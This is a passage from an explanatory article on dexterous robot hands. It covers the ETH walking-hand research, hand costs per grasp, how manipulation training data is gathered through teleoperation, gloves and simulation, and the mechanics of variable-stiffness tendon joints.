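Several companies now divide the work between fast and slow software. AGILINK, for example, has one layer that directs the hand's movement and another that responds to touch. A research system called T-Rex, which pairs slow movement planning with fast touch processing, improved results on 12 contact tasks by more than 30%. But even software that runs 1,000 times a second will act on old information if the sensor readings arrive late.

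The ETH tests avoided most of this difficulty because computer keys and plastic cubes tolerate a wide range of forces. The policy learned to keep the hand balanced while pressing, which requires some indirect control of force. But the researchers did not test whether the hand could apply a particular force or hold anything fragile.

### Cost

The hand is among the most expensive parts of a humanoid. Much of the cost comes from its 16 to 20 miniature motors, each 6 to 8 millimetres across. A few European companies lead the market for these motors. Chinese alternatives cost 30% to 40% as much but, according to the survey, are still behind at the smallest sizes.

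Simple hands are already cheap. One with six degrees of freedom costs about $930, and the parts for the open-source Aero Hand Open cost $314. Among the more complex hands, Unitree's Dex5-S has two more degrees of freedom than the WUJI hand and costs well under half as much. Sales in China are forecast to grow from an estimated 19,200 hands in 2025 to about 70,000 in 2026.

For a company that uses robots all day, the price matters less than the price divided by the hand's working life. If a $16,000 hand lasts for 300,000 grasps, each grasp costs

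$16,000 / 300,000 = 5.3 cents,

or $430 to $530 a day at warehouse rates. A $6,500 hand with the same life would cost 2.2 cents per grasp. If the WUJI hand lasted for a million grasps, it would cost 1.6 cents. Making the expensive hand last longer could therefore save more than replacing it with a cheaper one.

The ETH project does not make the hand cheaper, but it might save some owners from buying a separate small robot.

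### Training data

Chatbots learned from text that people had already written. There is no comparable store of finger movements, forces and contacts, so humanoid makers have to record them.

The most direct way to collect data is to have people operate robots by remote control. Each hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time and costs an estimated 500 to 1,000 yuan in China. Operators usually cannot feel the object, so they handle it differently than they would with their own hands. Recording people who wear sensor gloves is faster, and in the DexWild project it was 4.6 times as fast as remote control.

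More data helps if it resembles what the robot will do. In the EgoScale project, increasing the human training video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours raised the average share of a task that a robot completed from 30% to 71%. LiberAI, which uses a newer WUJI hand, got better results from 10,000 hours of glove recordings than from 2 million hours of web video. Its robot then succeeded in 36% of 600 trials of tasks it had no specific training for, but in only 10.5% of the trials of tasks with several steps.

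Tesla has the same difficulty. Tangermann reports that its robots still take days to learn basic tasks despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. According to Lambert, the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise in an "Optimus Academy". If 10,000 robots each practised for eight hours a day, they would produce 80,000 hours of data daily. They would also use 20,000 hands, and if those wore out in a month or two, durability would limit the supply of data as well.

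Kazemipour and colleagues needed no human recordings because they trained their policies in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Their result therefore has the most to offer on the shortage of such recordings. Engineers had already used simulation to teach hands to turn and grasp objects, and the ETH work adds a hand that learned to carry itself while doing something else.

The method works best when software can simulate the task accurately and score the result easily. Walking meets both conditions, because the ground is simple and the score can depend on speed and direction. Folding a shirt is much harder, because cloth bends in many ways and it takes some thought to write a formula that rewards a half-folded sleeve. Humanoid makers will probably still need human data for most household work.

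### What humanoid makers could reuse

The ETH method works through the hand's built-in controller, so it is useful to companies that buy hands and cannot rewrite the software that drives the motors. These companies could use a software update to add a skill to hands that customers already own.

The calibrated simulator may be the most useful part of the work. Grasping commands pass through the same motors and filter as walking commands, so the measurements of stiffness and delay should still apply. One team has already used simulated practice to teach this kind of hand, a WUJI, to use scissors and a screwdriver.

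The ETH hand would need more measurements. The team measured how the middle and end joints of the fingers move but did not run the same tests on the knuckles, which matter a great deal in a firm grip. They measured fingertip friction in just three pulls, with results from 0.80 to 0.97. A hand that grasps glass, cardboard and wet plastic will meet a much wider range of friction.

Tendon-driven hands like Tesla's would need more than that, because a simulator that matches the cables today may not match them next month. Engineers trained a neural network to predict the tendon forces, which reduced the gap between simulation and reality by 41% on one set of real fingers.

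### Fingers that can change their stiffness

The WUJI hand needs stiff fingers to stand on and soft ones to handle delicate objects, but its locked joints are always stiff. The muscle-like mechanisms that Katzschmann suggested to Öz for gentler contact would address this conflict.

Human joints solve this with pairs of muscles that pull in opposite directions. If both tighten, the joint stays where it is but becomes harder to move. A robot can copy the effect with two springy tendons, provided that each becomes stiffer as it stretches. Suppose the pull of a tendon is a × x², where x is its stretch and a is a constant, and both tendons start with a stretch of e. Moving the joint a small distance d lengthens one and shortens the other, so the pull back towards the starting position is

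a(e + d)² − a(e − d)² = 4aed.

The stiffness is therefore 4ae. Stretching both tendons twice as far makes the joint twice as stiff without moving it. With ordinary springs, whose pull grows in proportion to the stretch, the extra tension would not change the stiffness.

Springy joints can also protect the hand. The German Aerospace Center's Awiwi hand, which uses opposing elastic tendons, survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer. Its designer argued that a hand this tough could learn by physical trial and error without expensive damage. In a separate experiment, a gripper with an adjustable joint was 60% more successful than a rigid one at putting a peg into a hole.

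Such mechanisms would create new problems. Each joint needs a pull in both directions, which can require more motors, and springy fingers are harder to simulate than stiff ones. The actuators also need space. One existing hand with artificial muscles keeps them in the forearm, so it could not detach from its arm and walk without the forearm.
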